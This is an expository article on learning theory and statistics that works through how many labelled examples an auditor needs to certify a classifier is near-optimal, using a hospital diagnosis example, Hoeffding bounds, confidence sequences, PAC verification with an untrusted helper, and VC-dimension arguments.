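# How Many Labels It Takes to Certify That a Classifier Is Close to the Best in Its Class

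## What near-optimality means and what the auditor may ask for

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two categories, such as harmful and harmless messages, or blood samples that point to a disease and those that don't. Computers learn such rules from labeled examples, whose correct category is already known. Labeling often costs money, because a doctor has to examine the patient or a reviewer has to read the message. The company that trains a classifier may have many labeled examples. A customer, regulator or independent auditor usually has far fewer, and still has to decide whether the classifier is any good. One precise version of this question is whether the classifier's accuracy is close to the best that any classifier of a given kind could reach. Learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs, provides the terms for stating it.

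Suppose a hospital buys a classifier that predicts a disease from blood measurements. A patient's label is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The population is all the patients on whom the hospital will use the classifier, represented formally as a probability distribution over pairs of an input and a label. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) uses err(h) for the error of a classifier h, which is the probability that h gives the wrong label to a random member of the population. An auditor can only estimate err(h), using the share of mistakes on a sample of patients.

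The auditor compares a classifier's error with the errors of a fixed set of classifiers, called the class. One example is the set of all rules that add up weighted measurements and compare the total with a cut-off. The best-in-class error, opt, is the lowest error that any classifier in the class has on the population, and the excess error of the audited classifier h is err(h) − opt. The audited classifier need not belong to the class.

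A classifier's excess error depends on the class it is compared with. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 between 0.5 and 0.85 and 0 elsewhere. A threshold classifier gives label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off and 0 to the rest. The best cut-off is 0.5, which mislabels only the numbers above 0.85, for an error of 15%. An interval classifier gives label 1 to the numbers between two end points and 0 to the rest, and one interval matches the true labels exactly. The threshold at 0.5 therefore has an excess error of zero against the class of thresholds and 15 percentage points against the class of intervals.

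Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that opt can be above zero for two reasons. The class may contain no rule that fits the labels, as with the thresholds in the toy case, or the inputs may not determine the labels. For example, if one in ten patients with the same measurements is ill, every classifier errs on at least 10% of those patients. A larger class can remove only the first source of error.

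The tolerance, ε, is the largest excess error the auditor will accept. The failure probability, δ, is the largest acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Neither can be zero when the evidence is a random sample, because an unlucky sample may contain many near-copies of the same patient, and even a representative sample misses some fine detail of the population.

### How learning theory measures the complexity of a class

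The number of classifiers in a class is a poor guide to its complexity. There are infinitely many thresholds, for example, but they form a very simple class. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling each point 0 or 1, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

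Thresholds can shatter a single point. For example, a cut-off at 2 gives the number 3 label 1, and a cut-off at 4 gives it label 0. Thresholds cannot shatter two points, because a threshold gives label 1 to everything above its cut-off and so cannot label the smaller number 1 and the larger number 0. The class of thresholds therefore has d = 1.

The class of intervals has d = 2. Intervals can label the points 1 and 2 in all four possible ways. The interval from 0 to 3 gives both points label 1, the interval from 0 to 1.5 gives it to only the first, the interval from 1.5 to 3 to only the second, and the interval from 5 to 6 to neither. No interval can give three points, in order, the labels 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one.

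Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that linear classifiers, the weighted sums with a cut-off used in the hospital example, have a VC dimension of n + 1 when there are n features. In these cases d equals the number of adjustable parameters, but not in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a class built from sine waves that has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

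Shattering limits what an auditor can learn from a few labels. Suppose the class shatters a set of 1,000 points and the auditor knows the labels of 500 of them. Some classifier in the class labels all 1,000 points correctly, whatever the other 500 labels are. The known labels give no information about the rest, and a rival's perfect record on the 500 known labels is weak evidence that the rival is any good.

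### Two claims in one

To say that h is near-optimal is to say that err(h) ≤ opt + ε. This single inequality amounts to two separate claims about some number a:

- the error of the audited classifier is at most a;
- no classifier in the class has an error below a − ε.

If both claims hold, then err(h) ≤ a ≤ opt + ε. Conversely, if h is near-optimal, both claims hold with a = err(h). The first claim concerns one classifier, which the auditor can test on fresh examples. The second concerns every classifier in the class, usually infinitely many, including those that nobody has written down. A single classifier in the class with error below a − ε refutes the second claim. Failing to find one, even after a long search, does not establish the claim unless the auditor can show that the search would have found one if it existed.

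Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) note in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that a classifier with an error of 15% could be extraordinarily good or very poor compared with the rest of its class, and that it may be hard to find out which when the class is large and complicated. The toy thresholds show why the classifier's own error cannot settle the matter. If only the population changes, so that the true label is now 1 from 0.65 upwards, the threshold at 0.5 still has an error of 15%, this time between 0.5 and 0.65, but the threshold at 0.65 makes no mistakes. An auditor who measures only the threshold at 0.5 gets 15% in both populations, even though it is the best threshold in the first and has an excess error of 15 points in the second. The auditor would soon notice the better threshold in this example, but in a thousand-dimensional class there may be no obvious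 place to look.

If the auditor already knows that opt is zero, or at most ε/2, the second claim does not need a separate check. It is enough to check that err(h) is below ε, and Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the number of examples this takes does not depend on d. Their check also shows that an audit needs some slack. The auditor accepts if the classifier's error rate on the sample is at most 0.9ε. With high probability, this passes a classifier whose error is at most 0.8ε and rejects one whose error is above ε. A classifier between the two values may pass or fail, so a supplier who wants to be sure of passing has to deliver one with error well below ε. This shortcut does not work for a classifier with an error of 15% and a tolerance of 5 points, so its supplier has to defend the second claim.

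### What the auditor may have to work with

The number of labels an audit takes depends on how the auditor can get them. In the most basic kind of access, the auditor receives labelled samples, each consisting of a patient and the correct diagnosis, with the patient drawn at random from the population rather than chosen by the auditor. These samples are good evidence only if the classifier was final before anyone collected them. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) explicitly assumes this, and its guarantees don't cover an owner who can alter the model after learning the audit points.

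Inputs are often cheap to collect but expensive to label. The hospital may hold thousands of stored blood samples but have money for only a few hundred specialist examinations. Goldwasser and colleagues study separately the case where the auditor has plenty of unlabelled samples. Couteau and colleagues likewise separate the cost of drawing an input from the cost of running the model and getting its output judged. Which cost is larger depends on the application. Synthetic inputs cost little compared with records from real users, and a program can score some outputs almost for free, while others need an expert.

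A chosen label query gives the auditor more control, because the auditor picks a point and receives its label. Learning theorists call this a membership query. In its pure form the auditor may pick any point, which is realistic when a computer or a laboratory can evaluate arbitrary inputs. The hospital's auditor can choose which stored blood samples go to the specialist, but cannot make up a patient and ask for a diagnosis.

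Finally, the auditor may have a helper with more data or computing power, often the model's owner, whom the auditor does not trust. The owner wants the certificate, so it is reasonable for the owner to gather most of the evidence. The helper may also have better access to labels, for instance by choosing which points to query when the auditor has only random samples. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why a cryptographic proof that the training program ran as promised would not be enough. Such a proof cannot detect skewed training data, and even a faultless run on good data can produce a poor classifier. The auditor needs evidence of how the resulting classifier performs on the population.

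### Fixed labels and noisy labels

Labels are fixed if each point always gets the same label, and noisy if the same point can get different ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of two papayas that have the same colour and softness but taste different. Opt can be above zero even when labels are fixed. In the first toy population, every number had a fixed label, and the best threshold still erred on 15% of them.

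Whether labels are fixed or noisy determines how an auditor can catch a lying helper. With fixed labels, one mismatch between the helper's label and the auditor's own proves the helper wrong, but with noisy labels it proves nothing, because two honest parties can label the same point differently. Methods in which a helper supplies labels rely heavily on this single-mismatch check, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume fixed labels when they let the helper do the labelling.

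Real audits can fall between the two cases. An owner and an auditor may follow the same written instructions but judge ambiguous outputs differently, which Couteau and colleagues note is common in evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness. The two may disagree even if each is perfectly consistent, so an auditor who treats every disagreement as fraud would reject honest owners.

### PAC verification

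Goldwasser and colleagues turned the audit with a helper into a formal definition, PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": δ governs the "probably" and ε the "approximately". The auditor and the helper exchange messages, and at the end the auditor either outputs a classifier or rejects. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, restate the two conditions for the case in which both parties draw random labelled samples:

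- Completeness: with an honest helper, the auditor outputs a classifier whose error is at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any helper at all, the auditor either rejects or outputs a classifier whose error is at most opt + ε, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since an auditor who always rejects is sound and one who always accepts never turns away an honest helper. The honest helper must manage with a reasonable amount of data and computing time, while a dishonest one may have unlimited computing power and, in Mutreja and Shafer's version, may know the population exactly.

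Soundness protects the auditor only against accepting a bad classifier. A dishonest helper can always send nonsense and cause a rejection, so a rejection doesn't prove that the classifier was bad. The guarantee also covers only one audit at a time. With δ = 0.05, a supplier who submits twenty bad classifiers, each to a fresh audit, could have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

An auditor who ignores the helper and learns a classifier from scratch satisfies both conditions, but needs all the labels that learning requires. The definition is more interesting when the helper's work saves the auditor labels. The output classifier g may differ from the classifier h under audit, but it still supplies the missing second claim, a lower bound on opt. If g has excess error at most 0.02, then opt is at least err(g) − 0.02, so the auditor only has to measure the errors of g and h.

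Goldwasser and colleagues also allow a looser version, where the output's error can be as high as α · opt + ε for some factor α above 1. With α = 2 and ε = 0.05, a classifier with 15% error qualifies even if the best classifier in the class has only 5% error.

PAC verification is also more demanding than certifying a figure about one model. The protocols of Couteau and colleagues check the first claim above but not the second, for figures such as an accuracy rate or a rate of harmful outputs. A model that is far from the best in its class can therefore pass them if its owner states the rate truthfully.

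### A running case

Suppose the hospital's supplier claims an error of 15%, and the benchmark is the class of linear classifiers on 999 blood measurements, so d = 1,000. The auditor sets ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The two claims are that the classifier errs on at most 15% of patients and that no linear classifier on those measurements errs on fewer than 10%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a wrong verdict.

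Most theorems in the field give label counts only up to a constant factor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, for example, give the number of labels needed to learn a near-optimal classifier from scratch as (d + log(1/δ))/ε² times an unspecified constant. For this case, the formula gives about 400,000 labels if the constant is 1, about 40,000 if it is 0.1, and about four million if it is 10. Whatever the constant, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels, and doubling the VC dimension roughly doubles it. Counts with the constant set to 1 are therefore useful for comparing how methods scale, but an auditor should not use them as a budget.

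## Measuring the error of one classifier

The auditor can test the claim that the classifier errs on at most a given share of patients by counting mistakes, because the claim concerns only one classifier. The auditor draws n patients at random, obtains the correct diagnosis for each and runs the classifier on them. Each mistake scores 1, each correct answer scores 0, and the average score, p̂, estimates err(h). If the classifier was final before the draw, the scores behave like independent flips of a coin that lands on 1 with probability err(h).

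Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average can stray from the truth:

Pr(|p̂ − err(h)| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

The auditor wants this chance to be at most δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The tolerance in the running case is 5 percentage points. The auditor can use half of it for this measurement and keep the other half for the claim about rivals, so t = 0.025. With δ = 0.05, the measurement needs 3.69/0.00125, or about 2,950 labels. Halving t quadruples that number, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% raises it only to about 4,800.

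The formula contains neither the VC dimension nor the number of blood measurements. Complexity matters when an auditor uses one sample to judge many classifiers, because some of them will look good by luck, but here there is only one classifier and it is fixed in advance. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) gives the number of labels needed by a learner that must also make nearly the same predictions when retrained. Up to a constant factor, that number is d/(ρ²ε²) + log(1/δ)/ε², where ρ is the allowed chance that two training runs disagree about a given input. The VC dimension d appears only in the first term, which comes from learning. To show that the second term is unavoidable, Zhang puts the whole population on a single point, where the learner must determine which label is more common. This is again the same problem as finding which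 way a coin is biased by flipping it repeatedly.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every error rate, but that generality requires extra labels. A score that equals 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is only about 0.13 when p is 15%. If the auditor approximates the average by a normal distribution, about 780 labels give a margin of 2.5 points at an error rate of 15%. The normal approximation has no strict guarantee, and the auditor does not know p in advance, so 2,950 labels remains the safe number to plan for.

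### When the error is close to zero

Fewer labels are needed as p approaches zero, because the variance p(1 − p) also approaches zero. Suppose the auditor accepts a classifier only if it makes no mistakes on n random patients. A classifier with error above ε passes with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). This bound falls to δ when n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. Couteau and colleagues give the same count for checking a claimed error rate of zero. With δ = 0.05, the auditor needs 60 labels for ε = 0.05 and 300 for ε = 0.01, whereas estimating an arbitrary error to within half a percentage point takes about 74,000.

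Requiring a perfect record often fails good suppliers, because a classifier with a true error of 1% makes at least one mistake on 60 patients about 45% of the time. The auditor can instead take 181 labels and allow up to four mistakes. A classifier with an error above 5% still passes less than 5% of the time, while one with an error of 1% passes about 96% of the time.

A classifier that passes the test needs no further auditing, because opt cannot be negative, so err(h) ≤ ε implies err(h) ≤ opt + ε. Knowing that opt is near zero matters for classifiers that fail. If opt is 4%, a classifier with 6% error is within tolerance, but the test would probably reject it. Rejecting the same classifier would be correct if opt were zero.

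### Stopping early

A fixed count of 2,950 labels is wasteful when the classifier is plainly bad. If it errs on 30% of patients and the supplier claimed 15%, the auditor will strongly suspect a problem after a hundred labels. But stopping early because of that suspicion voids the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality covers one sample size chosen in advance, and an auditor who checks the results after every label gets many chances to be misled by an unlucky run. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that if an evaluator tests a deployed system on batch after batch, each time with a fresh fixed-size interval, the chance of at least one false alarm tends to one. With a 5% chance per batch, the overall chance passes 90% within fifty batches.

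A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The auditor may look after every label and stop at any moment. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work inside, gives a construction that needs nothing beyond Hoeffding's inequality. At sample size n the auditor spends only a slice of the failure probability, δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and uses the margin

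bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

The slices add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. So the chance that any interval misses is at most δ.

With 2.5 points of slack on the claimed 15%, the auditor must determine whether the error is above or below 17.5%. True errors of 30% and 5% are both 12.5 points from that threshold, so the margin only has to shrink to 12.5 points, which takes about 540 labels. Errors closer to the threshold take more labels to distinguish from it. This simple construction needs about 19,000 labels to reach a margin of 2.5 points, more than six times the number needed with a fixed sample size.

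Planning a few looks is a reasonable compromise. If the auditor schedules ten equally spaced looks in advance and allots a tenth of δ to each, the audit needs at most about 4,800 labels. The classifier with 30% error will usually fail at the first look, after 480 labels.

The same reasoning lets an auditor compare models from several suppliers and drop the weak ones along the way. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) proves that the guarantee still holds when the auditor drops models one at a time based on their scores so far, provided that the auditor draws the order of the test items beforehand and later decisions do not affect it.

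### Spreading labels unevenly

Simple random sampling gives every patient the same chance of being labeled, although labels from some parts of the population are much more informative about the error rate than labels from others. Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients are clear cases, on which the classifier errs 5% of the time, and 20% are borderline, on which it errs 55% of the time. The overall error is 15%, and the variance of a single score is 0.1275. Sampling the two groups separately, in proportion to their size, removes the variance due to the difference between their error rates. This leaves a variance of 0.0875, so the auditor needs 31% fewer labels for the same precision.

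The auditor does better still by sampling each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores, a rule called Neyman allocation. In the example, the borderline patients then get 36% of the labels, and the total saving rises to 41%. The auditor does not know the standard deviations beforehand, so the software of Merad and colleagues estimates them from an automatic judge's verdicts. Poor estimates of the standard deviations make the error estimate less precise but do not bias it.

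Importance sampling applies this idea to individual cases. The auditor gives each patient a known probability of selection, higher where mistakes seem more likely, and divides each result by that probability, so a patient with a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times. A single mistake on a patient with a tiny probability can therefore swing the whole estimate. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds confidence sequences for human checks made at unequal rates, and their worst-case margin grows in proportion to one over the smallest probability. An auditor can limit this effect by setting a minimum probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions, learned from past results, of which questions are worth asking next. Its intervals remain valid even when the predictions are poor.

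Some audits cover a fixed set of records rather than an open population. If the hospital only wants to know the error on 5,000 stored cases, each label leaves one fewer case unknown, and Serfling's inequality (1974) reduces the number of labels needed from 2,950 to about 1,860. The result does not apply to next year's patients.

### Combining a few labels with many automatic judgements

An automatic judge, often a large language model, can assess thousands of cases for little money. Its verdicts are biased, so the auditor cannot simply average them. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure and remove the bias. Let Y be 1 if the expert finds that the classifier is wrong about a patient, and let F be the judge's verdict on the same question. With n expert labels and N further cases that only the judge has seen, the estimate is

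λ · (average of F over the N cases) + average of (Y − λF) over the n cases

The weight λ sets how much the judge counts. For any weight chosen beforehand the judge's bias cancels, because F enters once with a plus and once with a minus. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance under the best weight, which simplifies to

(Var(Y)/n) · (1 − r² · N/(n + N))

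where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's. Var(Y)/n is the variance from expert labels alone. When N is much larger than n, the judge therefore saves a share r² of the labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same saving for comparisons between two machine translation systems, and point out that a judge whose verdicts run opposite to the expert's is just as useful, because the correlation enters squared.

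The squared correlation r² falls quickly as the judge becomes less accurate. Suppose the judge diagnoses each patient itself and marks the classifier wrong whenever the two differ. If the classifier and the judge each err on 15% of patients, independently of each other, r² is about 0.33 and the auditor saves a third of the labels. If the judge errs on only 5%, r² is about 0.68. The saving shrinks when the two share mistakes, and a judge that made exactly the classifier's mistakes would never mark it wrong, so its verdicts would be worthless. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the audited model can at best halve the number of labels needed, no matter how many cases it assesses. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and came only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

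Merad and colleagues measured the saving in expert labels on a public safety benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants, each with an expert's verdict on whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk. The judge, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, called about 65.5% of the conversations risky, against 52.5% for the experts, and its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers hid all but 100 of the expert verdicts. Combined with the judge's verdicts, those 100 labels gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone. The variance formula predicts about 140 for plain random sampling, and the best result came from sampling the benchmark's five subject areas separately. Choosing cases by the judge's stated confidence did no better than sampling by subject area. Intervals built from the judge's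 verdicts alone were narrower still but missed the true rate far too often.

A judge of that quality can be expected to give a saving of about a third, but many judges are worse. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with human choices between pairs of chatbot answers on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. If both outcomes are about equally common, that implies a correlation near 0.37 and a saving of roughly 13%. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a benchmark on which the method made the estimate much less accurate. With 100 human labels, the estimate that used the evaluator's raw scores had a mean squared error of 0.495, against 0.0014 for the human labels alone. An error that large on a rate between 0 and 1 suggests that the raw scores were on a much wider scale than the labels. Rescaling the scores fixed the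 problem, but the resulting estimate was only about 2% better than the one from human labels alone.

The guarantee is also weaker than Hoeffding's, because the usual intervals rely on a normal approximation. Gao and colleagues simulated small labelled samples and found that the standard test could report differences that didn't exist more often than its nominal 5%, partly because it estimates the variances from the same few labels. Merad and colleagues suggest at least fifty expert labels for each group the auditor estimates separately, and resampling methods when there are fewer. They say the assumption that fails most often in practice is that the labelled and unlabelled cases match. At the hospital, it would fail if the labelled patients came from last year and the unlabelled ones from this year.

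### Tuning a classifier on the test set

All of these counts assume that the classifier was final before the auditor drew the test patients. This assumption fails if the supplier learns the result, revises the classifier and has it scored again on the same patients.

In an extreme case, the supplier knows who the 2,950 test patients are but not their diagnoses, and the auditor reports an exact score after each submission. The supplier changes the classifier's answer for one patient at a time and resubmits. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if it is wrong. After 2,950 resubmissions, the supplier knows every diagnosis and can submit a classifier that gets a perfect score but still errs on 15% of new patients.

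A team can report a misleadingly low error without intending to. Suppose it tries 1,000 variants of its classifier, all with a true error of 15%, and keeps the one that does best on the test patients. Chance alone gives each variant's measured error a standard deviation of about 0.66 percentage points. If the variants' scores are independent, the best will have a measured error of about 12.9%, and the team will report an improvement that does not exist. Couteau and colleagues mention reported cases of developers whose models had adapted to the evaluation data and did worse elsewhere.

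If the supplier writes down all k variants before the auditor draws the sample, the repair takes few extra labels. The auditor divides δ among the variants and needs ln(2k/δ)/(2t²) labels, which is about 8,500 for 1,000 variants. More labels are needed when each variant depends on earlier results, because the auditor must then allow for every variant the supplier might have submitted after any sequence of results. If the auditor reveals only a pass or a fail, twenty rounds leave fewer than 2²⁰ possible classifiers, and the same formula gives about 14,000 labels. Revealing exact scores allows many more sequences and so requires many more labels. An auditor who will see a supplier repeatedly should therefore reveal as little as possible or else use fresh patients every time, which for twenty rounds with the same overall guarantee would take about 107,000 labels.

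### Letting the owner label and checking a few answers

The owner of the classifier can take over most of the labelling without the auditor having to trust the results. Let σ be the error rate that the owner claims, and let g be the gap between acceptable and unacceptable error. In the running case σ is 15%, and the auditor must reject if the true error is more than 5 points away from that, so g = 0.05. Couteau and colleagues describe a simple protocol for fixed labels, in which the owner acts as the helper:

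1. The auditor draws m patients at random and sends them to the helper.
2. The helper reports, for every patient, whether the classifier is wrong.
3. The auditor rejects if the reported error rate is more than g/2 away from σ.
4. The auditor picks k of the patients at random, labels them, and rejects if any answer from the helper was false.

The helper must answer for all the patients before learning which ones the auditor will check. If a share q of the answers is false, a random check fails to find a false answer with probability 1 − q, and all k checks fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, which is at most exp(−qk).

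A helper with a bad classifier cannot make q small. If m is large enough, the error rate among the drawn patients is within g/4 of the true rate. So if the true rate is more than g away from σ, the rate among the drawn patients is more than 3g/4 away. To pass step 3, the reported rate must be within g/2 of σ, so the helper must shift it by more than g/4. Each false answer shifts the rate by only 1/m, so more than a fraction g/4 of the answers, here 1.25%, must be false. The auditor catches such a helper with probability at least 1 − δ after 4·ln(1/δ)/g checks.

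If the auditor splits the 5% failure probability evenly between an unlucky sample and an unlucky set of checks, the helper labels about 14,000 patients and the auditor about 295. An auditor working alone needs to label 2,950. If the helper can label more patients, the auditor can label even fewer. With 88,000 patients, the sample's error rate is within about half a percentage point of the true rate, so the auditor can tighten step 3 and reject any reported rate more than half a point from σ. A dishonest helper must then falsify at least 4% of the answers, so about 92 checks are enough.

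Couteau and colleagues also give a version that needs less communication. The helper first commits to the total number of mistakes, then to the totals for each half of the list. The auditor picks a half at random and asks for the totals of its two halves, and so on until one patient remains, whom the auditor labels. If a total is false, the total for at least one of its halves must also be false, so repeated descents expose the error. Spot checks also work when the helper's labels are used to search a whole class for a better classifier.

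In any protocol of this kind, the auditor must draw the patients. Couteau and colleagues prove that when the error rates are well away from 0 and 1, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh random cases, however long the auditor and helper talk. The proof uses two populations whose error rates differ by 2g. In the worse population, a dishonest helper can behave exactly as an honest helper would in the better one, so only the auditor's own draws can distinguish the populations. The theorem establishes how the number of cases grows, but its constant is small. For the hospital, it proves only that the auditor needs at least about 21 patients, while the protocol uses 14,000. Couteau and colleagues also show that the auditor must check on the order of 1/g labels, and that either the auditor or the helper must evaluate on the order of 1/g² cases.

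Fresh draws are unnecessary if both parties can run the same generator of test cases from a random seed of their choice. The auditor then regenerates only the cases it wants to check, so it also runs the generator only on the order of 1/g times. If the seed comes from a public source that nobody can influence, such as a lottery result announced after the owner has fixed the model, the owner can evaluate the generated cases once and any number of auditors can check the result. The auditors must still keep their random choice of checks secret until the owner has answered.

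This saving comes with a weaker claim, because the certificate covers the generated cases. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between the generator and the real population, the error rate also differs by at most 2 points. The error rate within a small group can shift much more. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated cases, a bound from Couteau and colleagues allows a shift of up to 50 points.

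### When the owner and the auditor label differently

An honest helper will sometimes fail a spot check if the labels are noisy or if two experts read the instructions differently. Couteau and colleagues define the mismatch κ as the average disagreement between the two parties' scores. For yes-or-no labels, κ is the share of cases they would label differently. The auditor now counts mismatches and rejects if there are too many, instead of rejecting at the first false answer.

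An honest helper produces mismatches at a rate of at most κ. A dishonest helper has to shift the reported rate by about g, but up to κ of that shift can pass as genuine disagreement, so its mismatch rate is at least g − κ. The auditor has to tell these two rates apart, and they differ by g − 2κ. The helper's work therefore grows as 1/(g − 2κ)² instead of 1/g², and the number of checks the auditor makes grows as g/(g − 2κ)².

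The table gives rough figures for the running case, with g = 5 points and a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The calculation ignores the sampling error in the drawn patients and uses a normal approximation wherever κ is above zero.

| Mismatch κ | Honest helper's mismatch rate, at most | Dishonest helper's mismatch rate, at least | Auditor's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | about 75 |
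| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% | about 190 |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | about 370 |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | about 900 |
| 2% | 2% | 3% | about 3,700 |

By the same approximation, an auditor working alone needs about 880 labels to tell an error of 15% from one of 20%. At this gap, the helper is therefore useful only if the two parties disagree on fewer than about 1.5% of cases. With the larger constants in the theorem of Couteau and colleagues, the auditor needs about 7,300 labels at κ = 1%, more than the auditor would need alone even by Hoeffding's inequality.

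The auditor also has to know κ in advance, since the protocol does not measure it. The protocol certifies the error rate under the helper's labelling, so an auditor who wants the error rate under its own labelling must allow for a further κ.

For yes-or-no labels, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works when g is smaller than 2κ, whatever resources the parties have. Two populations can then look identical to the auditor while the error rates under the helper's labelling differ by more than g. For the hospital, this rules out any helper who disagrees with the auditor's specialist on more than 2.5% of patients. The 32% disagreement between GPT-5.2 and human raters far exceeds this limit, so an owner could not use such a model's labels of chatbot comparisons to certify a rate to within 5 points of the human one.

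## How many random labels it takes to rule out a better rival

The hospital's auditor can check the supplier's 15% figure with a few thousand labels, but must still rule out that some linear classifier errs on fewer than 10% of patients. If the auditor can only get labels for patients drawn at random, the obvious fallback is to train a rival classifier from scratch and compare it with the supplier's.

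### Learning a rival from scratch

The auditor draws n patients, obtains their diagnoses and searches the class for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on them. The auditor rejects the supplier's classifier if this rival clearly beats it.

A small sample is enough to detect a rival that really is better. If some linear classifier errs on 10% of all patients, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it because it was not chosen using the sample. On 2,950 patients, its measured error will be below 12.5% with a probability of more than 97%, in which case the search will find it or another classifier whose measured error is no higher.

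With a small sample, the search also turns up rivals that only look good, so an auditor who rejected suppliers on this kind of evidence would reject all of them. In the running case, 1,000 patients will normally form a shattered set, so some linear classifier makes no mistakes on them, whatever their diagnoses are. Even if the diagnoses were coin flips, some linear classifier would have a 50% chance of fitting 2,000 patients perfectly.

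The auditor therefore needs a sample on which no classifier in the class looks much better than it is. Mutreja and Shafer state the standard uniform convergence result, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. With probability at least 1 − δ over a random sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/t² labels, every classifier in the class has a measured error within t of its true error. If t is ε/4, the lowest measured error is within ε/4 of opt and the supplier's measured error is within ε/4 of the truth, so the measured excess error is off by at most ε/2. An auditor who accepts when the measured excess is at most ε/2 then accepts every best-in-class classifier and rejects every classifier whose excess error is above ε.

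Because t is a fixed fraction of ε, this is the formula that gave about 400,000 labels in the running case, with the constant set to 1. The failure probability accounts for only about 1,200 of those labels, and the VC dimension accounts for the rest.

The proof has to deal with infinitely many classifiers, and does so in four steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of the same size. If some classifier's error on the real sample is more than t from its true error, its error on the imagined sample is probably close to the truth. The two samples then disagree about that classifier by more than t/2.
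2. Only the 2n patients in the two samples now matter, and two classifiers that label all of them the same way count as one. A standard result, Sauer's lemma, shows that a class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most (2en/d)^d ways.
3. For any one of these labellings, a large disagreement between the samples has a probability of at most about exp(−c·n·t²) for some constant c, by the same reasoning as Hoeffding's inequality.
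4. Multiplying the number of labellings by this probability and setting the product equal to δ gives n of order (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/t². Michel Talagrand later removed the factor ln(n/d) with a finer argument.

The second step is the important one because there are about 10^120,000 ways to assign diagnoses to 400,000 patients, and linear classifiers on 999 measurements can produce at most about 10^3,000 of them. If a class could produce every possible assignment for any number of patients, it would always contain a rival that matched all the labels, and collecting more labels would not help.

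The figure of 400,000 labels is for the worst case, in which the best classifier still makes many mistakes. *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces* (Kontorovich and Larsen, 2026) gives a sharper form of the theorem. For a classifier with measured error s, the main part of the gap between measured and true error is of order √(s·d·ln(e/s)/n). At an error of 10%, this reduces the count to about a third, or 130,000 labels. Kontorovich and Larsen also prove that the sharper form cannot be improved for linear classifiers on two or more measurements. A linear classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample can still have a true error of order d·ln(n/d)/n.

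Learning methods more elaborate than picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes can work with fewer labels. Kontorovich and Larsen cite recent algorithms whose excess error is of order √(opt·d/n), and no algorithm can improve on that order except when opt is very small. If opt is 10%, about 40,000 labels are enough with the constant set to 1. The auditor does not have to know opt beforehand, because the learned rival's error, measured on fresh patients, gives an upper limit on it. All of these counts still grow in proportion to d.

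Fixed labels do not by themselves reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study populations where each point always has the same label, but no classifier in the class has to match all the labels. They cite a 2014 result by Ben-David and Urner that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still needs on the order of d/ε² labels. If a learner hardly ever sees the same point twice, fixed labels without a pattern look exactly like coin flips. Fewer labels are enough when a class has a finite diameter K, the largest number of points on which two of its classifiers disagree. Ben-David and colleagues show that the number needed then grows as K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε, leaving aside logarithms and the terms for δ. This does not help the hospital, because two linear classifiers on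 continuous measurements can disagree on infinitely many points.

### Why no audit gets below √d/ε²

The auditor can find a good rival by learning, but it only needs to know whether one exists, which could in principle take far fewer labels. Mutreja and Shafer prove that, for every class, the auditor still needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random labelled samples, even with a helper. The proof uses two populations that the auditor must tell apart.

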